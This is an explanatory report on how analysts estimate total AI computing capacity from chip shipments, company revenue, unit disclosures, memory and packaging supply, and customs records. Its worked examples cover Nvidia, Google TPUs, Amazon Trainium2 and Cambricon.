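# Estimating total AI computing capacity from chip shipments

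## What the estimate measures and how it is built

Total AI computing capacity is the amount of arithmetic that the AI chips of a company, a country or the whole world can carry out. Chip designers do not consistently disclose their sales, so analysts estimate capacity from shipments. They estimate how many chips of each model were shipped, multiply each number by that model's top speed, and add the results. They then reduce the total because some chips sit idle and the rest run well below full speed.

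Forecasters want the figure because computing power is one of the main inputs to AI progress. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) projected that the leading AI company's computing power would grow 40-fold by December 2027. That projection multiplies about tenfold growth in the world's stock of chips by about a fourfold increase in the company's share of it, so any error in the world stock causes a proportional error in the company's projected computing power.

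Other users want to compare countries. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, presented estimates of national AI computing clusters alongside trade figures for AI-related imports, and warned readers to treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that China's computing capacity is equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, with 90% confidence in a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Roughly a million of those are in data centres outside China that Chinese firms use remotely, so the total is much smaller if it includes only chips in China.

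In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which allows case-by-case licences for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau stay at or below half the number shipped to customers in the United States. One of the Bureau's stated purposes is to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding American ones, but the limit is set in chips rather than computing power. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that sales within the 50% limit would still dramatically improve China's capabilities. Testing that claim requires converting chip counts into computing power.

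### Chips, operations and number formats

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations in parallel. These are mainly the multiplications and additions on large grids of numbers that make up most of a neural network's computation. Examples include Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend. One finished package counts as one chip, even if it holds several pieces of silicon.

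A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measure an amount of work, such as the computation needed to train a model. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measure how fast a chip does that work. The spelling can be confusing because many writers use "FLOPS" for the speed and "FLOPs" for the plural of FLOP. Nvidia's specification table for the H100 uses both "teraFLOPS" and "teraFLOPs" in one row to mean trillions of operations per second.

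A computer stores each number as a string of bits, and a chip runs faster when it uses fewer bits per number. With 16 bits, a number can take 65,536 different values, with 8 bits only 256, and with 4 bits only 16. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Neural networks work well with less precise numbers, and over time developers have gone from 32 bits down to 8 or 4.

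The H100 follows the rule closely. Its peak throughput, the highest speed in the vendor's specification, is about 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. (Nvidia's headline ratings are twice these. As Nvidia (2024) notes on the data sheet, they assume sparsity, a shortcut for skipping zeros.)

An 8-bit operation counts as one operation, just as a 16-bit one does. In its guidelines for estimating the computing behind a model, the European Commission (2025) asks developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations can therefore double the number counted for the same chip in the same hour, so a speed reported without its number format is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

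### The H100-equivalent

Adding up counts of different chips does not give a useful total, because the chips differ in speed. According to ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese buyers legally acquired about 116,000 H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed, and about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with tighter US export limits. They acquired thirteen times as many H20s as H800s, but the H20s' combined arithmetic speed was only nearly twice as high, because each H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak.

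Analysts get round this by expressing every chip as a fraction or multiple of one reference chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, defines the H100-equivalent (H100e) in two steps:

1. Divide the chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by the H100's.
2. Multiply the ratio by the number of chips.

Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's 8-bit speed, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It chose 8-bit speed because developers now commonly run models in 8-bit formats and the major laboratories also train in them. For most chips, the choice of format barely affects the ratio, because chips tend to speed up by similar factors when the format uses fewer bits.

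The unit also accounts for chips getting faster, which a count of chips does not. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their combined capacity doubled to 2 million H100e because more of them were newer, more powerful models.

Definitions of "H100e" vary. Dean converts chips to H100e using total processing performance, the measure in US export rules, which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, and an H20 scores about 2,400, or 15% of an H100. Dean ignores any chip that scores below 4,000. Read literally, this definition excludes all 1.5 million of China's H20s, which equal about 224,000 H100e in Epoch AI's unit, a small share of the world total but a noticeable share of China's.

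The H100e, which Epoch AI calls an imperfect proxy, measures rated arithmetic and leaves out memory, networking and software. It again fits the H20 poorly. ChinaTalk considers that chip arguably better than the H100 at answering users' requests, because Nvidia gave it unusually fast memory.

### The calculation

With the chips counted and their speeds known, the rest is multiplication:

Delivered compute = (N₁H₁ + N₂H₂ + …) × S × U × L

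Each term in the brackets belongs to one chip model.

| Factor | Meaning | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| N, units | Number of chips of that model | Designers' revenue divided by average prices, company disclosures, analysts' counts, customs records |
| H, peak throughput | Highest rated speed of that model, in FLOP/s at a stated number format | Vendors' specifications |
| S, operating share | Fraction of shipped chips that are installed, powered, working and assigned to a job | Data-centre construction and power supply, satellite images, operators' statements |
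| U, model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) | Operations per second that the model's own arithmetic requires, divided by the chips' peak | Developers' reports on their training runs, benchmark results |
| L, time | Length of the period, in seconds | The analyst's choice |

Peak throughput is the most certain input, but even it can be uncertain. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports 16-bit ratings for Huawei's Ascend 910B from 280 to 400 trillion FLOP/s, depending on the variant. Evidence for the share of chips in operation is usually much weaker. Epoch AI tries to count chips at delivery, when they are ready to install but not necessarily online, so its count can include chips that don't yet have power and can't do any computing.

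The European Commission gives developers almost the same formula, C = N·L·H·U, for a single training run. If a run uses several kinds of chip, H is their average speed, weighted by the number of each, which is equivalent to the sum in the brackets. The formula omits the operating share because a developer counts only the chips used in the run, whereas an analyst who starts from shipments has to estimate how many chips were put into operation.

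Placing S and U outside the brackets is a simplification that applies the same values to every chip model. If old chips are idle more often than new ones, or if one vendor's software wastes more of the hardware's speed, S and U belong inside the brackets, with separate values for each model. Published evidence is seldom good enough to estimate these values.

This example uses 100,000 H100s over 90 days, with the 16-bit peak rounded up to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. It assumes that 80% of the chips are operating and that those reach an MFU of 40%.

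- Peak speed of all the chips: 100,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁰ FLOP/s
- Speed of the operating chips at full tilt: 10²⁰ × 0.8 = 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
- Speed they actually reach: 8 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
- Time: 90 days × 86,400 seconds = about 7.8 million seconds
- Work done: about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These chips could supply about 25 training runs of that size in the three months. One of the Commission's worked examples, a small language model that took 370,000 H100-hours, comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 50%. The chips could do that much computation nearly 400 times in the same period.

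Running at their peak 16-bit rate for the whole period, the 100,000 chips would have done at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The operating share and the MFU are both fractions of one, so they can only lower this figure, here to 32% of the peak. The maximum also helps catch errors. If someone mistakenly used Nvidia's headline 8-bit rating of 3,958 trillion FLOP per second and changed nothing else, the estimate would be nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, which is more than the chips could do at 16 bits.

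### Shipments, stock, capacity and work

A good deal of confusion about AI computing comes from treating four different quantities as one.

Shipments are the flow of chips delivered in a quarter or a year, while the cumulative stock is the sum of all shipments to date. In Dean's forecast, the world produced 11 million H100e in 2025 and had 18 million at the end of the year, so counting only that year's production would miss almost 40% of the stock. Epoch AI's reported growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024 refers to the capacity sold each quarter, and the stock may grow at a different pace. Epoch AI's cumulative stock also includes retired chips, but it expects their effect to be small because recent shipments are much larger than older ones.

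Peak capacity is the stock multiplied by rated speed. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the cumulative capacity as more than 15 million H100e, and ChinaTalk later cited an Epoch AI total of 20 million H100e. The match between that total and the number of chips is a coincidence, since H100e measures capacity in multiples of the H100's speed.

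Delivered work is the only one of the four quantities that is measured in FLOP, and published figures rarely measure it, even when their labels suggest that they do. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the "compute use" of five leading AI developers. For OpenAI in December 2025, the median is about 1.7 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million. OpenAI rents nearly all of that hardware, so a table of owners would look quite different. But the figure is still the peak capacity of the chips available to OpenAI. Calculating how much arithmetic they did in a month would also require the operating share, the MFU and the time.

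Converting capacity into work over a long period introduces another error, because the stock grows during that period. Dean estimates that it rose from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 18 million a year later. Multiplying the year-end figure by twelve months counts chips that arrived in December as if they had been working since January. If the stock grew linearly, it averaged 13.25 million over the year, so the year-end figure overstates the work by about 36%. The European Commission's method for training runs whose chip count changes also works here. It splits the period into stretches with a roughly constant number of chips, calculates the work in each, and adds the results.

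## Counting chips from company accounts, disclosures and component supply

Vendors seldom publish N, the number of chips of each model, but listed companies publish their revenue, so most estimates divide revenue by a price per chip. Companies occasionally disclose unit counts, which can be used to check or replace these estimates. The supply of the memory and packaging that every advanced AI chip needs provides further evidence.

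### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company, and calls them GPUs (graphics processing units). Epoch AI estimates its shipments since 2022 in four steps:

1. Take Nvidia's Compute revenue. Nvidia divides its Data Center revenue into Compute, which is mostly chips and servers, and Networking, which is the switches and cables that connect them. Compute made up 82–89% of the total between February 2023 and October 2025.
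2. Remove software and cloud services, which Nvidia also books under Compute. They brought in about $2 billion in 2024, out of roughly $100 billion, so Epoch AI treats 95–99% of Compute revenue as hardware.
3. Allocate the remainder to chip generations, quarter by quarter, mostly from what Nvidia's executives said when they presented the results.
4. Divide each generation's revenue by its average price.

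For a single chip model in a single quarter, this comes to:

Units = Compute revenue × hardware share × the model's share of hardware revenue ÷ average price

In the spring of 2025, for example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, its slowed-down chip for China, which made up about 13% of its Compute revenue. At Epoch AI's central price of $11,400, that is about 400,000 chips. For 2024, the quarterly figures in Epoch AI's January 2026 table add up to about 960,000 H20s, and analysts quoted by Reuters estimated roughly a million. This agreement is limited evidence that the count is right, because the analysts assumed a similar price, about $12,000 per chip, and the two estimates would agree even if that price were wrong.

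The third step relies on what executives chose to mention, which varies in detail. Nvidia reported $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, its newest generation at the time, for the quarter ending January 2025, and a quarter later said Blackwell made up "nearly 70%" of Data Center compute revenue. But it never reported the H100 separately from the H200, a version with more memory, so Epoch AI counts them together.

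Analysts' forecasts of the chip mix can fill gaps, but they often give shares of units rather than revenue. TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (April 2026) projected that Blackwell would rise from 61% to 71% of Nvidia's high-end shipments that year. Blackwell chips cost more than older ones, so their share of revenue would differ from their share of shipments, and confusing the two would give a wrong chip count.

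Prices are the weakest input because Nvidia publishes no price list for its flagship chips and large customers negotiate their own terms. Epoch AI bases its price ranges on press reports, analysts' estimates and production costs.

| Chip | Price per chip | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | Few reports, from a time of shortage |
| Nvidia H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | Analysts' reports and Nvidia's own totals |
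| Nvidia H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | Press reports |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | $33,000–42,000 | Rack prices, less networking |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | $38,000–49,000 | B200 price plus 10–20% |
| AMD MI300X | $10,000–15,000 | Analysts' estimates |
| Google TPUv7 | $9,800–14,700 | Production cost plus an assumed margin |
| Amazon Trainium2 | About $4,000 | An outside estimate of Amazon's cost |
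| Cambricon Siyuan 590, 2025 | About $8,500 | Revenue divided by units sold |

### The server premium

Nvidia sells some of its GPUs inside complete servers, so its Compute revenue also includes the other server parts, such as general-purpose processors, power supplies and casing. The right divisor for estimating GPU shipments is therefore the Compute revenue per GPU shipped, which is between the price of a bare chip and the price of a whole server divided by the number of GPUs in it.

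The price of a bare chip can be far below the price of a complete server divided by the number of chips in it. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated in 2023 that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $195,000, or about $24,000 each, while the complete server came to about $34,000 per GPU. One estimate of the premium for a full server, including networking, is 38%. At that premium, dividing revenue by the bare-chip price would give a count 38% too high if every customer bought servers, and dividing by the server price would give a count about 28% too low if every customer bought bare chips.

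For the H100, the real distortion was probably much smaller, because most customers bought servers assembled by other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro. A 2023 estimate put Nvidia's own H100 servers at 20% of its data-centre revenue. With a 38% premium, non-GPU parts would account for 5.5% of that revenue, and dividing by the bare-chip price would overstate the count by about 6%.

Blackwell prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia designed the chip to go into racks of 72 GPUs, called NVL72. Estimates of the price of a rack with B200s run from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Part of that money goes to Nvidia's networking business, and part goes to the other companies that build racks. Epoch AI estimated about $35,000–40,000 per GPU, then extended the range to $33,000–42,000 in what it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening".

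### Testing the model against Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave sales figures that offered outsiders a rare chance to check such a count. He said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) up to October for $100 billion, excluding China. The average price was therefore $25,000 per GPU.

Epoch AI's allocation produces a larger sum, with Hopper's share of Compute revenue totalling about $126 billion over the years. That equals 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. A chief executive might round 4.2 million to "4 million" but would be unlikely to round 5 million down that far. Epoch AI therefore favours a price nearer $30,000, and its model has 4.3 million Hoppers.

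That leaves $26 billion unexplained. Server parts might account for $7 billion, on the 5.5% estimate above. Epoch AI also assumes zero sales of the L40, a lesser data-centre chip, so any L40 revenue is counted as Hopper revenue. However, one analyst forecast only $2–3 billion in L40 revenue for 2023. Huang may have rounded the revenue down. Some of the money may also belong to other generations, although the executives' comments on the split were fairly specific.

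The 4.3 million also doesn't independently confirm Huang's figure. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its model use higher Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing it pushed the number of Hoppers above Nvidia's disclosure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. Adjusting to good evidence was sensible, but it means the Hopper figure can no longer be used to test the model.

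Blackwell is a better test. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs up to October 2025, again excluding China. Each Blackwell package holds two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and Huang was counting dies. The slide's small print reads, "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip". Counting each package as one chip gives 3 million. Multiplying 6 million by the B200's rated speed, which covers both dies, would double the estimate of the whole generation's capacity.

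Epoch AI's model gives a total of 2.54 million Blackwells (1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s), which is 15% too few. Rounding can't explain the shortfall, since 2.54 million packages contain only 5.1 million dies, and the head of a listed company would be more likely to round down than up.

Overly high price assumptions alone are unlikely to explain the gap. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, 2.54 million Blackwells are worth about $100 billion. If 3 million chips had sold for that amount, the average price would be $33,000, which is the very bottom of the range for the B200 and well below the range for the B300. The model's Hopper count is 300,000 above Huang's, and if the revenue from those chips really belonged to Blackwell, it would add about 210,000 Blackwells and close nearly half of the gap. Sales of cheaper Blackwell versions may explain some of the remainder. Those versions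 are also slower, so the model's error in computing power would be smaller than its error in units. Epoch AI has not resolved the difference.

An error of 15% is good for this kind of work, but the newest accounts will be harder to convert into chip counts. Nvidia reported Data Center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, nearly as much as in all of fiscal year 2025. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, splits that into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from other customers, which doesn't help separate chip revenue from networking revenue.

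Revenue now also has to be allocated to Rubin, Blackwell's successor. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that Rubin earned $20 billion in the quarter. At an illustrative average price of $45,000 per package, that would mean about 440,000 packages, and at $60,000 it would mean about 330,000. Rubin packages also contain two dies, so dies can still be mistaken for packages, as in Huang's slide.

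### Chips without a market price

For years Google was the only buyer of its TPUs, so they had no market price. Broadcom, a listed company, does the physical design, orders the chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and sells them to Google. Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs by dividing Google's estimated spending with Broadcom by what each TPU probably cost Google.

For fiscal 2024, the spending side goes like this:

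- Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors: $12.2 billion
- Share from custom AI chips rather than networking, according to its executives: 65–70%, or $8–8.5 billion
- Less about $1 billion that Meta, the other main customer, spent with Broadcom: $7–7.5 billion for TPUs

Meta's figure is public only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board.

The price comes from a bill of materials, a list of a chip's parts with the cost of each. For a TPU, that means the logic die, the memory, the packaging, and auxiliary items such as the circuit board and power delivery. Epoch AI adds these up and applies Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the selling price left over after production costs:

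Price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin. Small errors in the assumed margin can greatly change the estimated number of chips. Epoch AI considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible. If a TPUv7 costs $5,000 to make, those margins imply a price between $10,000 and $14,300, and the same revenue would represent 43% more chips at the lower price. Outside estimates of the TPUv7's price span a similarly wide range, from $8,000 to $13,000, and Epoch AI's central estimate is $12,000.

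Estimates of total computing power also depend on the assumed mix of chip models. When Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates in January 2026, mainly by assuming quicker switches to new models, the estimated number of chips rose by only 5%, but their combined computing power rose by 36%. Newer models can provide much more computing power for the same money. A billion dollars buys about 370,000 of the older v5e at $2,700 each, or 240,000 of the newer v6e at $4,100. Because the v6e is more than four times as fast, the smaller batch has about three times the computing power.

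The method is still usable with this year's accounts but requires more guesswork. Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, and the company forecast $21.7 billion for the fourth, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. July to September covers about one month of the third fiscal quarter and two of the fourth, so weighting the two figures by month gives about $20 billion. For an earlier quarter, Epoch AI assumed that 40% of the revenue was networking and that TPUs made up 85% of the rest. Applying those shares and a price of $12,000 per TPU gives about 850,000 TPUs, close to the roughly 800,000 that Epoch AI reports for July to September.

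The 85% TPU share may not hold for long. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive as saying that shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta are increasing. If the TPU share fell to 70%, the same revenue would mean 700,000 TPUs. Broadcom also ships TPUs for the AI developer Anthropic, so a TPU count no longer covers only Google's chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom has begun production shipments of another model, the TPU 8i, which needs its own cost estimate.

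AMD, Nvidia's main rival in general-purpose AI chips, combines revenue from its Instinct AI chips with revenue from ordinary server processors in its accounts. This makes Instinct shipments hard to estimate, even though analysts report the chips' prices. AMD executives said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, which gives a reasonably good estimate of that year's total. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could only estimate that Instinct made up 25–40% of data-centre revenue, or $0.8–1.3 billion. The top of that range is 60% above the bottom, and uncertainty about prices makes the number of chips less certain still.

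### When a company publishes units

Cambricon, a chip designer in Beijing, is unusually open. In its 2025 annual report it disclosed that it had produced 127,673 units and sold 117,436. These figures cover all its products, including small, cheap chips for devices outside data centres ("edge" chips). Epoch AI wanted only the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip, and separated it as follows:

1. The report gives growth in production of 409.84%, so Cambricon produced 127,673 ÷ 5.0984 = 25,042 units in 2024.
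2. It gives growth in sales of 201.57%, so Cambricon sold 117,436 ÷ 3.0157 = about 38,900 units in 2024.
3. Outside estimates put 2024 shipments of the Siyuan 590 at 25,000–26,000. Epoch AI therefore treats all 25,042 units produced as Siyuan 590s and the other 13,900 sold as edge chips.
4. Edge chips earned 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan each.
5. They earned 3.39 million yuan in 2025. At the same price, that is about 7,200 chips.
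6. Taking these away from the 117,436 units sold leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s in 2025.

The third step is uncertain because the production figure covers every product line, and some of those 25,042 units may have been edge chips. This has little effect on the 2025 count. Edge chips are only 6% of the units sold, so even if their number were off by half, the Siyuan 590 figure would change by about 3%. Using production instead of sales would cause a larger error, since Cambricon made about 10,000 more units than it sold.

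Cambricon's figures also provide a check on the revenue method. Revenue from its data-centre chips was 6.48 billion yuan in 2025, so each Siyuan 590 brought in about 58,800 yuan, or $8,500. In September 2025, press reports put the market price at 60,000–80,000 yuan. An analyst who had only the revenue and the middle of that price range would have counted about 93,000 chips, 16% too few. The estimate for Blackwell was also too low, by a similar margin. Reported prices tend to be closer to what smaller customers pay, while the largest buyers get discounts, so a count based on reported prices is more likely to be too low than too high.

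### The Trainium2 estimate that missed

Amazon's Trainium2 is the best public example of an estimate going wrong. Amazon buys the chips for its own data centres, so their number can't be estimated by dividing sales revenue by price. In January 2026, You et al. instead started from two very large sites that Amazon had built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Using satellite images and Amazon's statements, they estimated that the two sites together held about 1.3 million Trainium2s. They judged that this was roughly half of all Trainium2s and arrived at a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In a note in its table from that month, Epoch AI said it was relatively confident that the total was above 2 million.

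On 5 February, Amazon announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed". By that count, the estimate was 1.8 times too high, and the true figure lay well outside its range. Epoch AI adopted Amazon's number in March.

Two assumptions in the first estimate of Amazon's total were wrong. The estimate used Amazon's target of a million chips for the Indiana site, but Epoch AI now thinks that only about 714,000 were online there at the end of 2025. With 320,000 in Mississippi, the two sites held about 1.03 million, so the first figure for the sites was 1.26 times too high. The estimate also assumed that the two sites held 52% of Amazon's chips, while the later figures put the share at 74%, which adds another factor of 1.42. Together, the two errors made the estimate of Amazon's total 1.8 times too high. The larger error came from the share, which was a judgement about chips that nobody could see.

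Epoch AI has since published a more careful site-based model, with separate ranges for the chips at each site, the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s (70–85%) and Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s (60–90%). The resulting estimate is 1.9 million Trainium2s in total, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. This time the interval includes 1.4 million, but only near its lower end, and Epoch AI already knew that figure when it published the model. A site count provides a minimum, and estimating the total also requires knowing how many chips are elsewhere.

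Better evidence was available in early 2025, when Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2s that year. You et al. cited the forecast but set it aside as too low. Epoch AI now puts 2025 deliveries at about 1.1 million.

Amazon's disclosure is still open to some interpretation. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and Amazon gave the number five weeks after the end of the year. These uncertainties could cause errors in opposite directions, and Epoch AI suggests a margin of about 10%. The announcement also left out the newer Trainium3. As of February 2026, Epoch AI had not modelled that chip for lack of evidence.

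### Counting from memory and packaging

Morgan Stanley's forecast worked because almost all high-end AI chips go through the same few factories. TSMC makes the logic dies on silicon discs called wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the logic die. TSMC then joins the dies and memory into one package using a process called CoWoS. A chip count is too high if it would require more memory or packaging than the world produced.

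For packaging, the ceiling on the number of chips is:

Chips ≤ CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × share of packages that work

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI interpolates between industry reports. Those reports put capacity at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later, which works out to roughly 645,000 wafers for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 of them.

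The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many AI chips can be made, and sales figures give an estimate of that limit. The world HBM market was about $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At $15 a gigabyte, the 288 gigabytes in a B300 cost about $4,300, so that quarter's HBM was enough for about 2.6 million B300s, or for 9.3 million H100s, which carry 80 gigabytes each. A limit based on component supply is therefore of little use without an estimate of which chips were being made.

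A ceiling based on component supply also means little when the component is plentiful. Epoch AI compared the needs of the four largest American designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) with world supply. In 2025 they used only about 10% of the most advanced logic wafers, most of which go into phones, computers and other products. A designer could get more by outbidding other customers, so wafer supply put no useful limit on the number of AI chips. CoWoS supply did limit it between October 2024 and March 2025, when the four designers used 98–99% of the total. After TSMC expanded CoWoS capacity, their share fell to around 85%. Memory then became the tighter limit, and they were using 97% of it by the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI expects memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026), so memory should give the most useful ceiling for some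 time.

Epoch AI converts its own sales estimates into components and compares them with supply, so this is a consistency check rather than a separate count. The estimates pass, since Epoch AI puts the chance that the four designers' estimated needs for 2025 exceed world supply at about zero for CoWoS and 5% for memory. But the check is too coarse to settle smaller disputes. If Huang's figure of 3 million Blackwells is right and the model is missing 460,000, memory for the missing chips would have cost $1.3–2 billion at $15 a gigabyte. About $3.5 billion of the 2025 memory supply is not assigned to any of the four designers, so the supply limit is compatible with both Huang's figure and the model's.

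The unassigned supply is sometimes informative. In the last quarter of 2024 it jumped to 36% of the world's HBM, just before American export controls cut off sales to China. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December alone. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so those shipments would have been enough for up to 1.75 million chips. A bound like this may be among the better evidence available for a company that discloses little.

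Components are also made before the chips that contain them are sold. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a chip's logic wafer about ten weeks before the sale and that the chip enters packaging about eight weeks before it. For chips sold in a given quarter, Epoch AI therefore assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory to the previous quarter. If Nvidia sold 900,000 chips between April and June, 600,000 of them would count against the packaging capacity of January to March. Without this correction, the chip count is too high when production is growing. CoWoS capacity grew by about 70% during 2025, a rate of 8% every eight weeks. The exact delay for any one chip is uncertain, so annual comparisons are more reliable than quarterly ones.

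Some chips reach customers late or never. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. Earlier that year, when the United States restricted the H20, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of stock. Companies value their stock at production cost, so Epoch AI divided the write-off by the H20's bill of materials and got 600,000–700,000 chips, the same range as independent reports. Dividing by the selling price of about $12,000 would have given only 160,000. An upstream count includes these unsold chips, which a revenue count omits until Nvidia sells them.

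The commercial trackers use both component orders and shipments. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* produces one count for each chip model from orders for wafers, packaging and memory and another from shipments, then reconciles the two. Only paying subscribers can see the details, so outsiders can't check how the firm resolves differences between the counts.

### Which route to use for which vendor

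A published unit count is better evidence than any modelled estimate, as long as it covers the right product and counts packages. Without such a count, the choice of method depends on whether revenue or price is easier to determine.

| Vendor | Start from | Check against | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Compute revenue and prices | Executives' unit figures, memory supply | Price of the newest generation |
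| Google (TPU) | Broadcom's revenue and production costs | Packaging supply | Broadcom's margin, mix of models |
| Amazon (Trainium) | Amazon's disclosed units | Packaging forecasts, with large sites as a floor | Trainium3 |
| AMD | Executives' statements on Instinct revenue, and prices | Packaging supply | Instinct's share of data-centre revenue |
| Cambricon | Units in the annual report | Implied price against market price | Small, from edge chips |
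| Huawei | Analysts' production estimates | Memory supply | No revenue model to test them |

Epoch AI gives most of its estimates a 90% interval of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Judging by Blackwell and Cambricon, this is wider than necessary when both revenue and prices are available. The first Trainium2 estimate, however, was off by more than a factor of 1.5.

A wide range is most justified for Huawei. Epoch AI has no revenue model for the company and combines other analysts' figures. For 2025, these run from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 Ascend chips to SemiAnalysis's estimate of about 800,000. The low figure may cover only chips made entirely within China, and Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis's estimate because the analysis behind it is more detailed. That choice is reasonable, but it relies on one firm's analysis.

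## Counting chips from customs records

Company accounts show how many chips a vendor sold, but rarely where they ended up. Customs records can help, because most AI chips cross at least one border on the way from a packaging plant in Taiwan to a data centre. For each shipment, the trader declares a product code, a value, a quantity or weight, a country of origin and a destination. Statistics offices publish monthly totals of these declarations for each code and partner country. The totals don't identify chip models, so an analyst has to estimate the number of chips from their dollar value.

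### Which codes cover AI hardware

Product codes come from the Harmonized System (HS), and their first six digits mean the same thing in nearly every country. Countries can add their own digits, and US codes have ten in total. Four of the six-digit codes matter most for AI hardware.

| Code | Scope | AI hardware | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Complete servers, such as Nvidia's DGX | Ordinary servers |
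| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Baseboards carrying several GPUs, such as Nvidia's HGX | Other add-on units |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | GPU cards and modules | Gaming cards, circuit boards, casings |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare AI chips | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |

None of these customs codes isolates AI chips. The processor code is much too broad. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses it as a proxy for AI chips and puts world imports under it at $304 billion in 2023, about three times Nvidia's entire Compute revenue a year later. The American ten-digit code for GPUs, 8542.31.0040, is too narrow. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) notes that US imports under that code are far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest, and says the likely reason is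 that most GPUs cross the border inside graphics cards or servers, which have other codes.

The codes for computers also cover a lot of ordinary equipment. Jiang (2026) reported in *Global AI boom sees China's chip exports nearly double* that China exported more than $138 billion of data-processing machines and parts in the first half of 2026. That figure can't be treated as exports of AI servers, because China assembles many of the world's laptops. De Soyres and colleagues leave out the laptop code, 8471.30, and add up only the first three codes in the table. Even so, one of their examples of a product under 8473.30 is Nvidia's GeForce RTX, a line of graphics cards sold mainly to gamers.

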